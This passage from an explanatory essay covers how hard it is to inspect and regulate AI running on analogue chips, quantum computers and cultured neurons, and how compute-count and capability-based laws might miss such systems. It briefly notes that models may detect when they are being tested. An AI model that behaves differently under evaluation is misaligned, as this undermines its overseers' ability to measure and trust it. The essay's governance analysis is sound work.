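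On noisy hardware, replays are only approximate because the noise differs on every run. If a device doubles small differences at each step, a difference of 0.1% grows to about 100% in ten steps. A device that settles into a stable pattern may give the same answer every time despite the noise. Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a system fails once in 10,000 runs, inspectors who repeat the run 1,000 times have only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure. If the system were digital and fully logged, they could reproduce the failure by replaying the failed run once.

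### Why nobody can copy an unknown qubit

Quantum computers put a stricter limit on inspection, one that better instruments can't remove. Physicists write the state of a qubit as:

a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

Here |0⟩ and |1⟩ are the two ordinary values of a bit, and a and b specify how much of each is present. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability a² or 1 with probability b² (taking a and b as real numbers for simplicity), and destroys the combination. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved that a qubit in an unknown state cannot be copied, so an inspector cannot measure copies instead.

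Suppose a machine could copy ordinary bits, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. In quantum mechanics an operation acts on each part of a combination separately, so the machine would turn the qubit into:

a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

But two true copies of the qubit would be:

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) × (a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

The two results agree only if a or b is zero, in which case the qubit was an ordinary bit all along.

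Under the rule, inspectors can still copy a quantum program exactly, because it is a list of operations in an ordinary file. They can also copy the adjustable settings of the quantum neural networks built so far, which are ordinary numbers. Running the program again gives the same probabilities, though not necessarily the same outcome. By repeating a run many times, inspectors can even reconstruct the state it produces, but the work grows very quickly with the number of qubits. A full description of n qubits can need 4ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is about a million for ten qubits and about 10¹²⁰ for the 200 protected qubits that IBM is aiming for.

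Inspectors can also check a quantum computer without reading its state. In 2018 the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed how someone with only an ordinary computer could verify that a quantum computer had run a given program, assuming certain mathematical problems are hard even for quantum machines. This would show that the machine followed its program, but not why the program makes its decisions.

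### Electrodes among living cells

Living neurons are even harder to inspect. The chip in the 2022 *Pong* experiment had 26,400 electrodes but could record from only 1,024 at once, or about one for every 780 cells. Each electrode picks up spikes from the few cells nearest to it, and software uses the shapes of the spikes to estimate which cell produced each one. This method misses cells that are too far from an electrode or too quiet.

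Electrodes also don't measure the strengths of synapses, which probably store much of what the cells have learned. Researchers can map synapses by killing the tissue, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging the slices with an electron microscope. In 2025 a large American project published such a map for a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. The images show each synapse's size, which is only a rough guide to its strength. Even a perfect map might not explain a culture's behaviour, since biologists found that mapping the roundworm's nervous system didn't fully explain how the worm behaves.

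Researchers also cannot exactly repeat a run on a cell culture. The cells change in response to the signals they receive, and researchers have no way to restore their earlier state, so a second run starts from a different one.

| Hardware | Finding it | Reading its state | Repeating a run | Making sense of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital chips | Easy at large sites | Exact | Exact, with full logs | Partial |
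| Analogue devices | Harder if they save much power | Approximate, soon out of date | Similar, with new noise | Partial, and may differ by device |
| Quantum computers | Easier for types that need extreme cold | Program exact, unknown state impossible to copy | Same probabilities, outcomes vary | Little experience with large systems |
| Living neurons | Hard | A small sample of spikes | Not exactly | Poor |

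### Finding the machine

Large digital systems are easy to find, mainly because few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading accelerators, and ASML is the only company that sells the EUV machines TSMC uses to print them. A government can learn a lot about who has computing power from a handful of companies' sales records. The data centres are also hard to hide, because hundreds of megawatts of chips need a lot of visible cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimates the data centres' size from satellite photographs and building permits.

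A change of substrate could remove both clues. H100s need about 354 megawatts to supply 10²¹ FLOP per second. If Unconventional AI achieved its thousandfold saving, the same work would take 354 kilowatts, about as much as 300 American homes use, and the machine could fit in an ordinary office building. Someone growing neurons would buy the same incubators and nutrients as thousands of biology laboratories. Superconducting quantum computers are easier to spot because they need specialised refrigerators that cool them almost to absolute zero, but other quantum designs can work without these.

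The amount of computing a superintelligence needs matters as much for inspection as the material it runs on. If it needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run, it might fit on a few accelerators in someone's garage and use too little electricity to be noticed. Its training would probably have taken much more computing and been easier to spot, but the owner could have copied the weights to a dozen other places before inspectors arrived. Exact copying therefore helps people hide a system as well as inspect it. A mortal chip might be harder to find, but an inspector who seized it would have the only one with those settings.

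### Laws that count operations

Lawmakers have to specify in advance which machines should be inspected. Two laws base this on the amount of arithmetic used in training. Under one of them, the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce any large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

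California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher than the European one. According to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes integer and floating-point operations, as well as those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. Running at full speed, Meta's Prometheus data centre would pass the European threshold in under two hours and the Californian one in about 18.

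An analogue computer could do an enormous amount of work without reaching either. The EU defines a floating-point operation as a mathematical operation or assignment "involving floating-point numbers", which are a digital format, so adding two currents in a wire does not count as one. Any digital training beforehand would count, as would operations in the machine's digital parts, but a chip that learned entirely through its own physics, or a dish of neurons, might score close to zero.

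Regulators could try to convert physical processes into equivalent digital operations. This is fairly simple for an analogue circuit that multiplies its inputs by a 1,000-by-1,000 table of weights, since a digital chip would need about two million multiplications and additions to do the same. It's much less clear for coupled oscillators. A program that simulates them has to advance in small time steps, and halving the step doubles the number of operations, even though the physical process is unchanged.

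For living cells, the conversion is very uncertain. On Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a human brain performs about 10²² to 10²⁶ operations in its first thirty years. A living computer that learned as much as an adult would therefore stay just under California's threshold even at the top of the range, and could fall short of Europe's by a factor of a thousand.

Efficient learning on ordinary chips would escape in the same way. Developers estimate the training arithmetic of a language model with a simple rule, in which each weight takes about two operations per token to produce a prediction and four more to adjust:

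training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens

DeepSeek trained V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴, floating-point operations. That is about a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵, although V3 was among the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024.

An analogue or living computer could still count as an AI system in Europe, where the legal definition covers any "machine-based" system. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 include quantum computers, and biological systems that provide computing capacity. The Commission can also designate a model as high-risk in this sense even if it falls below the threshold, and can change the threshold as technology develops. But its lawyers would have to argue that a trained dish of cells contains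 a "model", a word that fits a file of weights much better than something inseparable from its hardware.

California has no such fallback. SB 53 defines AI broadly enough to include "an engineered or machine-based system", which could well cover neurons that a company grows on a chip, but they would not count as a frontier model without the required number of operations. Amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The state's technology department now reviews the definitions every year and makes recommendations, which take effect only if the legislature acts on them.

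### Definitions by capability

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a 2026 American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit superintelligence outright. Their summary, released on 3 September, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, or AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition included no operation count and did not mention chips.

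The wording seems to have narrowed by the time they introduced the bill later that month. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, or one capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The September summary would cover a system that only equals people, but the first half of the bill's definition would not.

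An analogue superintelligence would very probably fall under this definition, which is based on capability and not on how the machine computes. A living one probably would too, though lawyers could argue about whether it is "artificial". A 2020 federal act describes AI as a "machine-based system". A culture of neurons on an electrode chip arguably fits that description, but a person with a biologically improved brain, one of Vinge's four routes, does not.

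The bill would also prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems well below superintelligence if they have even one of six "precursor" characteristics. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists among these a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Read literally, the last could cover a small dish of neurons learning to play *Pong*, because neurons learn by changing their own connections, yet it might not cover a far more powerful language model whose weights stay fixed. A court might well reject that reading, but the example shows how a capability that sounds independent of the hardware can depend on it.

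Critics think the list is far too broad even for ordinary chips. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one characteristic is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate it. On that reading, the leading companies would already be in breach and could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations. This would be a particular problem for the maker of a mortal chip, who might have no reliable way to find out which of the six characteristics the chip had.

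The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also opposes the bill in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause might be necessary. His objection, that a permanent ban by one country is excessive, applies to any kind of hardware.

Other bills in Congress depend less on a definition of superintelligence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and block dangerous models. Evaluations of behaviour would work on any substrate, but if the regulator used California's count to decide which systems to evaluate, an analogue or living computer might never be evaluated. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sets duties according to the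 developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Size doesn't depend on substrate, but this rule would put lighter duties on a small laboratory with an important new device.

Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. This would considerably slow the growth of silicon computing, but it would do little to restrict a machine efficient enough to run in an existing office.

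### Counts, capabilities and cost

Counting operations has the advantage that a developer can calculate the total before training starts, so a small company can be sure it is exempt without hiring anyone to test its models. Inspectors can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Training with more operations has also generally produced more capable models, so the count has been a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first.

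People who prefer definitions by capability reply that arithmetic itself harms nobody. A capability definition still applies when someone finds a more efficient algorithm or builds a new kind of computer. But developers may not know what a system can do until they have built it, and by then a ban on development has already failed. Someone also has to measure the capability, and models may detect that they are being tested. Testing would be harder still on hardware that nobody can copy or replay, because every test might change the machine.

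The two approaches work better together. A count brings a system to the regulator's attention, and tests determine what it can do. To use both on a different substrate, the regulator needs something other than operations to count. The EU AI Act already lets the Commission, when designating a model, judge the amount of computation from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training. Cost and duration could apply to a mortal chip or a culture of neurons as easily as to a data centre. Energy use would be a poor guide for the chip or the neurons, because saving energy is one of the main reasons to build them.
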